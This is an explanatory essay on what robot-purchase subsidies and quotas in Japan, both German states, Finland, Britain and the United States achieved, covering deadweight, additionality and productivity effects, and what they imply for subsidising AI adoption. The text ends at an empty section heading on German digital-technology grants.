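# What government subsidies for buying robots achieved, and what they imply for subsidising AI

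## What a robot subsidy is and how its effect is measured

A robot subsidy is public money that lowers the price of an industrial robot for the firm that installs it. Since about 1980, governments have paid such subsidies or ordered factories to automate in Japan, East and West Germany, much of the rest of Europe, the United States, South Korea and China. They generally feared that firms would otherwise buy too few robots or buy them too late.

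Several governments now pay firms to use artificial intelligence for much the same reasons. This is called AI diffusion policy. "Diffusion" is economists' term for the spread of a technology into productive use, here across firms and public bodies. The US export rule of January 2025 known as the AI Diffusion rule is unrelated and concerned the sale of advanced chips abroad. Using AI is also different from owning compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI models.

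### What counts as a robot, and how many there are

Most robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Its definition, given in *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), follows an international standard. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, meant for industrial automation. A manipulator is a set of jointed or sliding segments, usually an arm, and doesn't include the gripper or welding torch on the end. "Automatically controlled" rules out an arm that a person steers with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that the owner can change the robot's motions without altering its mechanics, and "multipurpose" means that it can switch to another kind of job, with mechanical changes if necessary. The IFR therefore excludes automated warehouses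 and devices built only to load a machine tool or assemble circuit boards.

Subsidy programmes often cover more than robots. For *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, Ma (2024) searched Chinese municipal documents for robot subsidies and accepted "automation" and "smart devices" as keywords alongside robotics. South Korea's programme pays for "smart factories", which use networked production software but do not necessarily contain robots.

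Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now have 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. China installed 59% of the new robots. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

To compare countries of different size, the IFR divides robots in use by employment. Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The Spanish trade magazine behind Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* carried the latest figures in November 2026. The five largest markets look very different on the two measures:

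| | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 |

Robot density depends as much on the count of employees as on the count of robots, and China's employee count has been heavily revised. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (April 2026) ranked it 22nd, with 166 in 2024, because it used updated labour data from China's statistics bureau. IFR also reported that China's density grew 17% over the year, so the corrected figure for 2023 must be about 142, less than a third of the original.

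Older studies contain the same error. *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?*, from the US think tank ITIF, estimated that in 2022 China had 12.5 times as many robots as its wage levels would predict, using a density of 392. If that density was too high by the same proportion, the multiple falls to about four. China would still have many more robots than its wages predict, but the excess that subsidies might explain would be much smaller.

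The stock of robots is an estimate. Outside Japan, where the national robot association does the calculation, the IFR adds up twelve years of installations and assumes that every robot works for exactly that long. Müller mentions a pilot study from 2000 that suggested an average nearer 15 years, and expects some of the newer low-cost robots to last less than five. Suppliers may also report shipments instead of installations. This makes subsidies harder to judge, because a robot that a firm buys to get a grant and never uses can still raise the country's robot density for twelve years.

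### Why a government might pay

A firm that would profit from a robot already has a reason to buy one. Anyone arguing for a subsidy has to explain why the firm doesn't buy the robot anyway, or why the firm's own profit is the wrong way to judge whether it should.

One reason to subsidise robots is that some of the benefit goes to other firms. The first factory in a district to install welding robots trains technicians who later change jobs, gives local installers practice and shows nearby firms whether the robots work. The factory pays for all this but gets only part of the return. Another reason is that some firms cannot borrow enough, or cheaply enough, to make investments that would be profitable. In Ma's model, firms that face expensive credit automate less than would be efficient. Firms may also not know what a robot could do for them. *Subsidisation vs Information Provision as Instruments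 of Technology Policy*, by David and Stoneman, compares subsidising purchases with supplying information, using a model of how a technology spreads among firms that differ and are still learning about it. If lack of information is the main obstacle, sending an engineer to advise firms may do more than a discount, and cost less.

Labour shortages are a fairly weak argument for subsidising robots, because they give firms a reason to buy robots even without a subsidy. A shortage of workers tends to push up wages, and a robot pays for itself sooner where wages are high. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reported that the IFR expects an ageing population and labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand for robots.

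Rivalry between states is another reason given for subsidising robots. China's current five-year plan makes robotics central to its industrial system, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). ITIF treats China's lead in robot use as a warning to the United States. Stoneman's (2009) lecture slides on technology policy list "international comparisons", with a question mark, as a possible reason to intervene and market failure as the probable one. That order seems right, because a high international rank in robot use is worth paying for only if the robots do something useful. The case for a subsidy therefore still depends on the other reasons.

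Jane Heffner, president of the IFR, a trade body, attributes China's success in modernising its industry to its national robotics strategy, but her praise is not an evaluation of that strategy. China also has the world's largest car industry, which would have bought many robots without the strategy.

### The instruments

The simplest subsidy is a grant, in which the government pays part of the price of a robot that the firm buys. If the government pays only after the purchase, the firm must first find the full price, so the grant is little use to a firm that cannot borrow. A subsidised lease avoids this problem because the firm pays by the month. A tax credit reduces the firm's tax bill, so it does nothing for a firm that owes no tax unless the government pays out the unused credit.

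Accelerated depreciation lets a firm deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profits sooner. Tax law normally spreads the deduction over several years (five for a robot in the United States, according to Müller, and five in the German car industry). At a 25% tax rate, deducting the cost of a $40,000 robot saves $10,000 of tax either way, but the firm can get it all now instead of in five yearly instalments of $2,000 starting now. At 5% interest the instalments are worth about $9,100 today, so acceleration is worth $900, or a little over 2% of the price. For a firm that borrows at 15% it is worth nearly $2,300, provided the firm has profits to deduct from.

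Free advice helps a firm find out whether a robot is worth having but doesn't change the robot's price. A quota, used in planned economies, requires factories to build or install a given number of robots, whether or not they would have chosen to.

Adoption subsidies, also called demand-side subsidies, are public money that lowers the price of a technology for the firm that uses it. They include grants, tax breaks and cheap leases. Producer subsidies, or supply-side subsidies, go to the firms that make the technology. In practice, adoption subsidies can also benefit producers. Under a local-content clause, the government pays the subsidy only for locally made equipment, or pays a higher rate for it, so the subsidy also helps local robot makers. Even without a clause, a seller who knows that every customer has a 20% grant may raise the price and keep some of the money.

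### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Suppose a city pays 20% of the price of every robot that local firms buy. Each robot costs $40,000, so the subsidy is $8,000 per robot, which is Ma's figure for a typical Chinese city subsidy. Firms buy 1,000 robots, and the city pays $8 million. Without the subsidy, the firms would have bought 700.

The 300 extra robots are the programme's additionality, the subsidised purchases that would not have happened without the subsidy. The other 700 are deadweight, purchases that would have happened anyway. The city spent $8 million, so each additional robot cost it about $26,700, not the nominal $8,000.

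The cost per additional robot is the nominal subsidy per robot divided by the share of purchases that were additional. If only 200 of the 1,000 robots had been additional, each of those would have cost the city $40,000, the same as buying a robot outright and giving it away. Below that share, giving robots away would have been cheaper. The $5.6 million spent on deadweight is a transfer from taxpayers to the owners of firms that were already buying robots, which is rarely what a city council intends.

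A simple model that Stoneman uses shows which robots are which. A firm buys when the yearly gain from the machine is at least the yearly cost of having it, that is, when

*g ≥ r × P*

where *g* is the gain, *P* the price and *r* the yearly cost of each dollar tied up in the machine, here taken to include interest and wear. With *r* at 15%, a $40,000 robot must bring in $6,000 a year. The subsidy cuts the price to $32,000 and the hurdle to $4,800. Robots that gain more than $6,000 are deadweight, and those between $4,800 and $6,000 are additional. So every additional robot earns less than its full cost. Unless other firms benefit as well, the city has paid for machines that were not worth buying.

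The result is different for a financially constrained firm. If its *r* is 25%, its hurdle is $10,000 without the subsidy and $8,000 with it. The extra robots it buys because of the subsidy each gain it between $8,000 and $10,000 a year. That is well above the $6,000 a year they would cost a firm with ordinary credit, so they are good investments that the constrained firm was missing. A city that pays every buyer the same 20% adds both kinds of robot, and a count of robots will not show how many there are of each.

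Timing can also make the programme look more effective than it was. Some of the 300 robots may be ones that firms would have bought a year later anyway, and some firms may have put off a purchase once they heard that a subsidy was coming.

### Judging the result

Buying robots can raise a factory's labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so it rises almost automatically when a machine takes over a job. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it does not rise merely because a firm owns more machines. If a plant goes from 100 workers to 80 and makes as much as before, its labour productivity rises 25%. But if the new robots cost as much each year as the 20 workers did, the plant has saved nothing and its total factor productivity is unchanged. Total factor productivity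 can even fall while output rises, as it does in Ma's model of Chinese industry under a 20% robot subsidy.

A subsidy can also lead to overcapacity, which means that an industry's firms can persistently produce more than they can sell at prices that cover their costs. One sign of overcapacity is a low utilisation rate, the share of installed capacity in productive use. But the rate falls in any recession, so a low rate alone does not establish overcapacity. Adoption subsidies can cause overcapacity among the firms that use robots, and among robot makers if they expand to meet demand that lasts only as long as the grants.

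None of these measures shows what would have happened without the subsidy. The example gave this number as 700, but in practice it can't be observed and has to be estimated. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a subsidised group with the change in an unsubsidised one. If output per worker rises by 12% in subsidised cities and by 7% elsewhere, the estimated effect is five percentage points. This method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the subsidy.

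That condition is hard to meet, because governments do not hand out subsidies at random. In Ma's data, the 63 Chinese cities that introduced a robot subsidy averaged 483 robotics patent applications between 2010 and 2018, and the 219 others averaged 67. Cities with more tax revenue and more large manufacturers were more likely to start one. Ma therefore weights the unsubsidised cities so that, as a group, they resemble the subsidised ones before the policy began. Weighting cannot correct for competition between the two groups. If subsidised firms take orders from unsubsidised ones, the policy makes the comparison group do worse, and the estimate comes out too high.

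Research on what happens to firms that buy robots measures the effect of the robots, not of a subsidy. Firms that buy without help tend to be those with the most to gain, while a subsidy can only change the decisions of firms that would not buy at full price. The 700 deadweight robots in the example may have greatly benefited their owners, but the subsidy didn't cause those benefits, because the firms would have bought the robots anyway.

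## Automation programmes in Japan and the two German states, 1979 to 1992

Japan, West Germany and East Germany all tried to speed up factory automation in the 1980s. Japan offered small firms cheap credit for robots, and West Germany gave firms grants for linking design and production by computer. East Germany, where the state owned nearly all industry, told factories how many robots to build.

### Japan: cheap credit for small firms

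Japanese firms were buying robots well before the government offered them money to do so. They imported the first ones in 1967 and began making their own a year later. According to GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a set of case studies by the US Congress's audit office, the industry grew with little or no government help until the late 1970s. Rising wages gave firms a strong reason to buy. In 1970 the average robot cost as much as employing a worker for 4.6 years. By 1978 the figure was 1.7 years, because labour costs had tripled and robot prices had hardly changed. For playback robots, which repeat movements stored in memory, it fell from 12 years to under four.

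Small firms had more reason to want robots than the big car and electronics companies, because they found it harder to attract workers, but they had less capital to buy them. In April 1980 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) backed a new company, Japan Robot Leasing (JAROL), to lease robots to small firms. Twenty-four robot makers and ten insurers put up its capital of 100 million yen. The government contributed none of that, but the state-owned Japan Development Bank lent JAROL about 60% of its operating funds at low interest. These loans came to 420 million yen in the 1980 financial year.

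JAROL paid the maker in full when a lease began and collected the money from the user over about five years. It made no profit and borrowed cheaply, so it could offer better terms than private leasing companies, which often didn't want small customers anyway. Unlike the Development Bank, commercial banks also tended to hold back 10 to 20% of a loan as a deposit. If the deposit earns nothing, an 8% loan with a fifth held back costs 10% on the money the borrower can spend. JAROL was also trying to provide engineers to advise small firms.

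JAROL also benefited the robot makers by giving them a ready market and relieving them of inventory costs, according to a 1983 US International Trade Commission (USITC) study of the robot industry. It leased only machines made by its members, which had much the same effect as a local-content clause. Even so, many makers opposed joining, and the talks to persuade them lasted about a year. A representative of one firm told GAO that the makers believed they had to join because the government backed JAROL.

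JAROL signed 52 leases in its first full year, worth 1.143 billion yen, more than twice what it had expected. MITI officials estimated that small or medium-sized firms accounted for 90% of the leases. USITC reported that 435 devices were leased in 1981, worth $14 million, and estimated that 790 were leased in 1982, worth $26 million. Total Japanese robot shipments in 1982 were about $599 million, so even if none of that year's leases would have happened without the scheme, it accounted for only about 4% of the market.

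It was also very cheap. If the Development Bank charged two percentage points less than the market rate, the subsidy on 420 million yen of lending was 8.4 million yen a year, less than the price of two average robots.

The government introduced a tax break in the same month. Firms could deduct an extra 13% of a robot's price (later 10%) from their taxable profits in the first year, on top of ordinary depreciation. GAO reports one estimate that a firm combining all the available allowances could deduct 52.5% of the price in the first year, but only 13 points of that came from the robot allowance. If total deductions still could not exceed the price, the allowance only let firms deduct that 13% earlier. Deducting it four years early is worth about 0.6% of the price, at a 25% tax rate and 5% interest, so probably few firms bought a robot because of it. According to USITC, Japan's loose definition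 of a robot let firms claim the allowance on a wide range of mechanical devices.

Loans to small firms had a larger budget, 5.8 billion yen in the 1980 financial year, or about 7% of the value of all the robots that Japanese makers shipped in 1980. Two public lenders offered ten-year, low-interest loans to firms that installed robots for dirty or dangerous work, with repayments starting after the second year. However, the budget does not show how much was lent, and the officials and businesspeople GAO interviewed described JAROL as the most widely used measure.

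Opinions differed on whether the assistance was necessary. MITI officials argued that small firms were unwilling or unable to get robots on their own, but accepted that it was too early to judge the results. One analyst thought the assistance unnecessary because the robot makers were large companies that could pay for their own research. That may be true, but MITI's argument was about the makers' small customers. Some industry representatives thought the programmes helped create demand, but acknowledged that the industry would have kept developing without them.

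The sales figures support the industry representatives. Japan's robot association initially forecast shipments of 43 billion yen for 1980, but actual shipments were 78.4 billion yen. The difference was about 30 times the value of JAROL's first year of leases.

The US government's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* (1991) argued that American robot makers were at a disadvantage because their Japanese and West European competitors had received substantial government assistance. This argument is more plausible for research funding than for leasing support. Japan budgeted 30 billion yen over seven years for research on advanced robots, a subsidy to producers that was far larger than the cost of JAROL.

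JAROL may still have mattered a lot to its customers, since private leasing companies often turned such firms away. But neither GAO nor USITC compared them with similar firms that had no lease, so it is unknown how many of the robots they would have acquired without the scheme.

### West Germany: grants for the computerised factory

West Germany had about 3,500 industrial robots in 1982, more than any country except Japan and the United States, according to USITC. The federal research ministry subsidised the broader use of computers in manufacturing. From 1984 to 1987 it helped firms introduce CAD/CAM (computer-aided design and manufacturing), in which engineers design a part on a screen and use the same data to program the machine that cuts it. From 1988 to 1992 it subsidised computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), which extends the shared data to other tasks such as ordering and scheduling,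 with or without robots.

The CIM programme spent 300 million DM on more than 1,200 firms over four years, or just under 250,000 DM per firm. *Evaluation of the indirect-specific promotion of manufacturing technology* (Wengel, Lay and Dreher, 1995) describes an instrument that clearly emphasised user firms. "Indirect-specific" means that the ministry chose the technology but not the individual projects, and any firm that met the conditions could apply. Officials don't have to decide which firms have the best plans under this approach, but they have no good way to turn down a firm that would have gone ahead without the grant.

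Unlike Japan's leasing scheme, the German programmes came with systematic evaluations, carried out by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI). For CAD/CAM, ISI analysed statistics and documents, and surveyed and interviewed companies that had received aid and companies that had not (Schneider and Wengel, 1989, *CAD/CAM-Förderung des BMFT. FhG-ISI legt Abschlußbericht der Evaluierung vor*). It asked whether the aid had made CAD/CAM spread faster, how the technology affected recipients' competitiveness, and whether the programme had unintended side effects.

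The CIM study, *Wirkungsanalyse der indirekt-spezifischen CIM-Förderung im Programm Fertigungstechnik 1988-1992* (1994), ran alongside the programme and used a similar mix of data. It also covers planning, training, the organisation of work and the firms that sold CIM systems. A firm can buy the software and then fail to use it properly, so such a study should cover training. It should also cover suppliers, because they can raise their prices when buyers receive grants.

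The abstracts of these evaluations set out the questions but give no figures for faster diffusion, competitiveness or deadweight. If only a quarter of the CIM projects depended on the subsidy, the ministry paid about a million DM for each firm that would not otherwise have invested.

Surveying firms that received no grant is a clear improvement on counting grants, but the firms that applied were probably already interested in CIM, and some may already have had plans for it. Asking managers what they would have done without the money isn't very reliable either, because they have an obvious reason to say the grant was decisive.

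### East Germany: a quota for robots

East Germany was short of workers, and its leaders expected robots to free some of them for other jobs. Haustein and Maier set out the official economic case in *The Diffusion of Flexible Automation and Robots* (1981). The five-year plan for 1981 to 1985 was meant to save the working time of 300,000 workers, a quarter of it through robots. A robot had to pay for itself within three years, compared with 12 years for a normal investment, so it had to work two or three shifts a day.

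Their figures show that a robot left idle for most of the day was a waste of money even by the official reckoning. A welding robot cost about 300,000 marks and replaced two or three workers per shift. Preparing the workplace could add another 50 to 100%. With that included, a robot used on a single shift cost between 150,000 and 300,000 marks for each worker replaced, compared with an average of 100,000 marks in the East German economy. On three shifts, the cost fell to between 50,000 and 100,000 marks per worker, which made the investment look good.

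East Germany's robot targets rose quickly. In May 1979 the party and the government ordered the machine-tool ministry to produce 1,410 robots by 1985. The labour savings that officials announced in spring 1980 implied about 2,500 robots for the whole country. By the end of that year Günter Mittag, the party secretary for the economy, wanted at least 9,000. In April 1981 the party congress raised the figure to 40,000 to 45,000, with little extra investment to pay for them.

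Ahrens (2012), in *Rationalisierungseuphorie und Innovationsschwäche*, used archive records to follow the programme inside the Fritz Heckert combine in Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz), which made machine tools. A combine was a group of state-owned factories under common management. This one was supposed to build robots, use them in its own factories and eventually supply them along with its machine tools.

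The ministry wanted the Heckert combine to put 20 robots to work in 1980. In August 1979 the combine's director, Rudolf Winter, warned that only ten of the planned uses would make sense. The robots were meant to feed parts into numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a coded program, and the combine didn't have enough of these tools. Winter asked for a lower quota. About two weeks later the minister, Rudi Georgi, refused and told the combine to speed up.

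Heckert assembled its 20 robots by the end of 1980, although some still lacked parts. Three were in use, two in the main plant and one in the combine's research centre. Engineers had sent the design drawings to other combines before they finished testing the prototype, and then had to change robots already in production. The main plant installed three further test models in honour of the 1981 party congress, but they were available for only 5 to 50% of the planned time. An internal expert report that Winter co-signed estimated that freeing a worker with a robot cost about twice as much in East Germany as in the West.

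The party congress then made the quota many times larger, and the combine changed its approach. At the end of 1981 its managers planned to produce 1,970 pieces of "industrial robot technology" by 1985, giving each device only the functions its immediate job required. They told their factories to choose simple, reliable equipment over complicated machines. Of the 45 devices the combine had put to work in 1981, six were "process-flexible", meaning that a user could freely program their movements along several axes. This is close to what Western statistics counted as a robot.

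This choice had some merit, because a simple loading arm that works all day is more useful than an advanced robot that works 5% of the time. Ahrens accepts that the restriction may have made sense in the short run, but thinks it probably made it harder for the combine to follow later developments abroad.

Officially the programme was a great success. East Germany reported more than 56,600 industrial robots in use at the end of 1985, well above the target. The figures look quite different if they include only process-flexible machines:

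| | Official robot count | Process-flexible only |
|---|---|---|
| Heckert combine, put to work in 1981 | 45 | 6 |
| East Germany, in use at the end of 1982 | over 17,000 | just over 1,000 |
| East Germany, produced in 1985 | 14,938 | 1,043 |
| East Germany, planned production 1986 to 1990 | 75,000 to 80,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |

The plan for 1986 to 1990 at least set a separate target for process-flexible robots. But factories made only 1,760 of them in 1989, when even the lower target required 2,000 a year.

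### Why a target for counted robots lowers their quality

Suppose a workshop has 10,000 hours of labour. A simple loading device takes 100 hours to build and a freely programmable robot takes 1,000, and each counts as one robot. With a quota of 20, the workshop can build up to eight programmable robots and fill the rest of the quota with simple devices. If the ministry raises the quota to 80 without providing more labour, the workshop can build at most two programmable robots. The higher quota therefore results in fewer of the machines the ministry wanted, even if nobody cheats. Ahrens describes Heckert's focus on the simplest possible devices as quite rational under central planning.

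East German robot makers had no domestic competition, so their customers had little choice. In a market, a firm that needed a programmable robot would normally refuse a simple loader built to fill the maker's quota. Heckert expected trouble finding customers for its 1981 robots because users wanted a more modern control system, but it built them anyway. The East German combines also intended to leave installation and maintenance to their customers, whereas Western makers usually provided both.

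Japan also counted robots loosely. Haustein and Maier noted that only 7,000 of its 70,000 robots in 1979 were freely programmable. The loose count made Japan's lead over other countries look larger than it was, and it let firms claim a tax break on fairly basic machines. But Japanese firms were spending mostly their own money, so they presumably bought simple devices because they were worth having. A low share of advanced robots is therefore not evidence of waste. The evidence of waste in East Germany is the idle machines and Winter's ten unnecessary robots.

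On a narrower count that is comparable between the two states, East Germany had 133 robots per 100,000 industrial employees in 1986 and West Germany had 145, so the quota seems to have produced a substantial number of real robots as well. Ahrens took these figures from a 1991 book that does not explain how they were calculated. He also points out that East Germany was much further behind in numerically controlled machines, without which a robot could do little for productivity. Winter had made this objection in 1979. Even a stricter count of robots would not have revealed the shortage, because numerically controlled machines are not robots.

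East German factories would probably have had trouble with robots under any policy, because they had worn-out equipment, depended on poor suppliers and were supposed to avoid Western parts that cost foreign currency. The quota therefore doesn't explain all of this. The detailed evidence comes from a single combine, and some of it from inspectors who relied on what factories told them. The factories may well have blamed others for their own failures.

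The case also doesn't show that subsidies in market economies have the same effect. A Japanese firm could ignore JAROL and a West German firm could choose not to apply for a CIM grant, but Winter could not refuse the 20 robots. A firm that receives a 20% grant still pays 80% of the price, so it has a good reason not to order a machine it can't use. That reason weakens as the subsidy approaches the full price, because the firm then loses little by leaving the robot idle.

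## Machinery grants, tax breaks and advice centres in Europe and the United States since the 1990s

Governments in Europe and the United States have continued to help manufacturers buy machinery since the 1990s, mostly through grants and tax breaks that let firms choose the machines. Few of these schemes cover only robots. But economists know much more about the effects of some of them than about the effects of Japan's robot leases, because they could link subsidy records to company accounts and census data.

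### Finland: grants for small manufacturers

The closest thing to a trial of robot grants comes from Finland. Between 1994 and 2018, regional offices there gave firms, mostly small manufacturers, €758 million towards new technology, with the EU and the Finnish government typically paying half each. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) tracked manufacturers for five years before and five years after they applied.

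The average firm had 17 employees. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15 to 35% of the cost, so the total cost was roughly €230,000 to €530,000. The office paid once the firm had proved its costs. Firms could choose any technology as long as it was new. Most bought physical machinery such as robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools, and only 5% mentioned software or other IT.

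Hirvonen and colleagues compared successful applicants with rejected ones, because applicants tended to be more profitable than ordinary manufacturers and already planned to invest. Officials rejected about 15% of applications. Sometimes the budget had run out or the firm had missed a deadline, but sometimes the project looked too small to matter or the firm was in financial trouble. Successful applicants might therefore have grown faster than rejected applicants even without the money.

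To deal with this, Hirvonen and colleagues used the evaluation report that an official wrote on each application. Software turned each report into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for reports with similar meanings. They then trained a program on past decisions to estimate each application's chance of approval from those numbers. If two firms both had an estimated chance of 0.8, the official had described them about equally favourably. Holding this estimate constant makes the comparison fairer, because if only one of the two firms got a grant, the reason was less likely to be something that also affected its growth.

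The method isn't perfect. One application scored 0.94 and still failed, because the machine was second-hand and of minor value. A minor purchase would probably have led to less growth anyway, so that rejection was not just bad luck. But adjusting for the scores made almost no difference to the result, and neither did using a control group of similar firms that had not applied. The slides for Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri's *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (2025) give all three versions:

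| Winners compared with | Extra machinery investment | Extra employment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | €108,000 | 23.2% |
| Rejected applicants, adjusting for the officials' reports | €100,000 | 23.4% |
| Similar firms that had not applied | €128,000 | 21.7% |

They again found similar effects when they used a change in the programme's definition of a small firm, which altered who got priority. The estimates are not very precise: the 95% confidence interval around the 23.4% is about 9% to 38%.

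Winners' revenue rose by about 30%, and they became more likely to export. The mix of skills did not change. Average education rose by about 0.4 years in both groups, and the estimates rule out the grant having added more than 0.15 years. Welders and machinists made up much of the workforce both before and after the new machines arrived.

Hirvonen and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in revenue per worker or total factor productivity, although 30% more revenue from 23% more workers is, taken at face value, about 6% more revenue per worker. Profit margins stayed at around 5%.

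### Why the firms grew without becoming more productive

The applications help explain this. Hirvonen and colleagues read each firm's plans for the money and found that 74% mentioned expansion, while only 14% mentioned workforce motives such as saving labour. Nearly a third wanted to make a new product. One manufacturer of pistons for industrial engines bought a robot arm and a computer-controlled machine tool. The robot took over some tasks, but the firm bought the machines mainly to make larger, lighter pistons that its old equipment couldn't produce.

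Applicants had some reason to stress expansion, since one aim of the programme was to create jobs. However, many of the same firms also answered a confidential EU survey unrelated to the grants, in which 43% rated customer-specific solutions as a highly important goal and 21% rated lower labour costs that highly. This gap is smaller than the one in the applications, but in the same direction.

The lack of a productivity gain is harder to explain given that 52% of applicants said they hoped to raise productivity. Some may have tried and failed. Others may have removed a bottleneck at one stage and then hired people for the rest of the process, leaving output per worker across the whole firm about the same. Survival may also matter, because grant winners were somewhat more likely to stay in business and the main comparison includes only firms that did. If the grants kept a few weak firms going,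 those firms would lower the winners' average productivity.

Each euro the programme granted was associated with about one euro of extra machinery investment. Since grants covered 15 to 35% of the cost, this implies that only about 15 to 35% of the subsidised spending was additional, and that firms would have spent the rest without the grants. For each additional machine, the government spent roughly the machine's full price in grants.

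Hirvonen and colleagues are cautious about the one-for-one figure, because firms that received larger grants may have differed in other ways. Comparing winners with losers gives a slightly better return, about €100,000 of investment for an €80,000 grant, but even then most of the subsidised spending would have happened without the grant. The losers didn't catch up over the next five years, so the grants did more than bring investment forward.

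The programme looks better when judged by the jobs it created. It cost about €40,000 per job, similar to what managers said they spent on machinery for each worker. But some of those workers would have had jobs elsewhere. About 46% of new hires at the winning firms did not come from another job, including people leaving education. Counting only those hires, the cost is about €87,000 per job. That figure is probably too high, because some of the firms that lost workers will have replaced them.

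### Which firms the Finnish result describes

Finnish managers told the researchers that the grant was unlikely to affect firms already planning a large investment, or firms too constrained to make one. The 23% therefore applies to firms that invested, or invested somewhat more, because of the €80,000. It doesn't follow that doubling the grant would double the effect, or that a firm with no interest in new machinery would grow by 23% if a government persuaded it to buy some.

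The study also provides little evidence about financially constrained firms, which have the strongest case for a subsidy. Only 6.3% of the surveyed firms named lack of credit as a highly relevant obstacle to innovation, and firms with more debt did not respond more strongly. This is to be expected, because the programme excluded firms in financial difficulty and paid only in arrears.

The kind of manufacturing matters too. These firms made specialised goods in small batches, and replacing workers with machines usually has a high fixed cost that only a long production run can recover. One chief executive said the company could automate assembly, but would have to commit to particular models and parts, which it often needed to change. A car plant or a cement works might use the same grant differently.

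Robots do not seem to be an exception. Hirvonen and colleagues looked separately at applications that mentioned robots, lasers or computer-controlled tools, and found no significant differences between them. The few firms that mentioned only workforce motives had a smaller increase in employment and some shift towards educated workers, but that group is too small to support a reliable conclusion.

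### British grants and an American tax break

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance gave firms in poorer areas grants towards investment. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, firms had to pay 65% of the cost and show in advance how the project would create jobs. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, so that subsidised firms would be less likely to take customers from local competitors.

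Governments give this kind of help to areas that are already struggling, which can make a useful grant look useless. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, avoided this problem by using changes in the European rules on subsidies, which could make an area gain or lose eligibility even if its economy had not changed. They found that raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%. Unemployment also fell in areas eligible for higher subsidies, so the programme did more than move workers between local employers.

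Criscuolo and colleagues found that the subsidy raised investment and employment at existing firms but had no effect on total factor productivity. The gains came entirely from small firms. Large companies took the money and did not expand, so the subsidy to them was essentially all deadweight.

The United States has relied more on the tax system. Since 2001 it has almost continuously offered bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately. The US Treasury expected the version passed in 2017 to cost $285 billion between 2019 and 2028, far more than the Finnish programme.

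All manufacturers could use the tax break, so there were no rejected applicants to serve as a control group. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) instead compared the third of plants that gained most from it with the rest, using confidential census data from 1997 to 2011. The plants that gained most were those whose equipment normally takes longest to deduct, because they benefit more from deducting the cost at once.

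The plants that gained most increased their investment by 15.8% more than the others did, and by 2011 their employment was 9.5% higher in relative terms. Much of the increase was in production workers, whose numbers rose by 11.5%. Output also grew, but productivity did not. Average earnings fell by 2.7%, which Curtis and colleagues attribute to the plants employing more young and less educated workers.

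The investment response is surprisingly large, given that accelerated depreciation is worth only a little over 2% of a robot's price to a firm with ordinary credit. It is worth more for equipment whose cost normally takes longer to deduct, so the policy favoured robots less than many other machines. One explanation for the large response is that firms care a lot about having the cash now. Curtis and colleagues cite earlier research that found the strongest response among small firms and those whose tax bills fell immediately.

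The three policies produced rather similar results:

| | Finland | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Grant for 15 to 35% of the cost | Grant for up to about 35% of the cost | Faster tax deduction |
| Effect on employment | 23% more at firms that won | 10% more manufacturing jobs for a ten-point higher maximum subsidy | 9.5% more at plants that gained most |
| Effect on productivity | None detected | None detected | None detected |
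| Public cost per job | $44,000 | $27,000 | $53,000 |

The costs per job are not strictly comparable. The British and Finnish figures cover jobs at the subsidised firms; Hirvonen and colleagues quote the British one from Criscuolo and colleagues. The American figure, from *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2020), is based on employment in whole counties, so it takes account of jobs lost at nearby competitors. Hirvonen and colleagues also cite two studies of grants in Italy's least developed regions, which put the cost per job at $43,000 and $68,000. One of those studies found no gain in productivity, and neither did a study of EU-funded grants in Hungary.

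### Do the machines replace workers in the end?

Curtis and colleagues conclude that tax breaks for investment do not lead manufacturers to replace workers with machines. In their model, 90% of the extra demand for production workers came from plants producing more because their costs had fallen. The rest came from capital and production workers being complements, meaning that a plant uses more workers for a given output when machines get cheaper.

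Garrett and colleagues report less reassuring results, although all three also worked on the plant study. In their county data, employment rose and then levelled off, while the capital stock kept growing. They infer that machines become easier to substitute for workers over time. If so, a study that stops after five or ten years could miss some of the job losses.

Jobs can also disappear at competitors that got no subsidy, and a study of only the subsidised firms will miss those losses. Acemoglu et al. (2025) cite several studies of aggregate data that found robots had harmed production workers. The Finnish firms sold to customers around the world, so any jobs they displaced were probably spread across many countries and would not appear in Finnish data.

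Not every business subsidy adds jobs while leaving productivity unchanged. In *The Impact of EU Grants for Research and Innovation on Firms' Performance*, Kátay, Mosberger and Tucci (2025) found that EU research grants improved productivity but had no significant effect on employment. A firm that buys a second standard machine usually needs someone to run it, but developing a better process may not require extra staff.

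### Germany: advice and grants for digital technology

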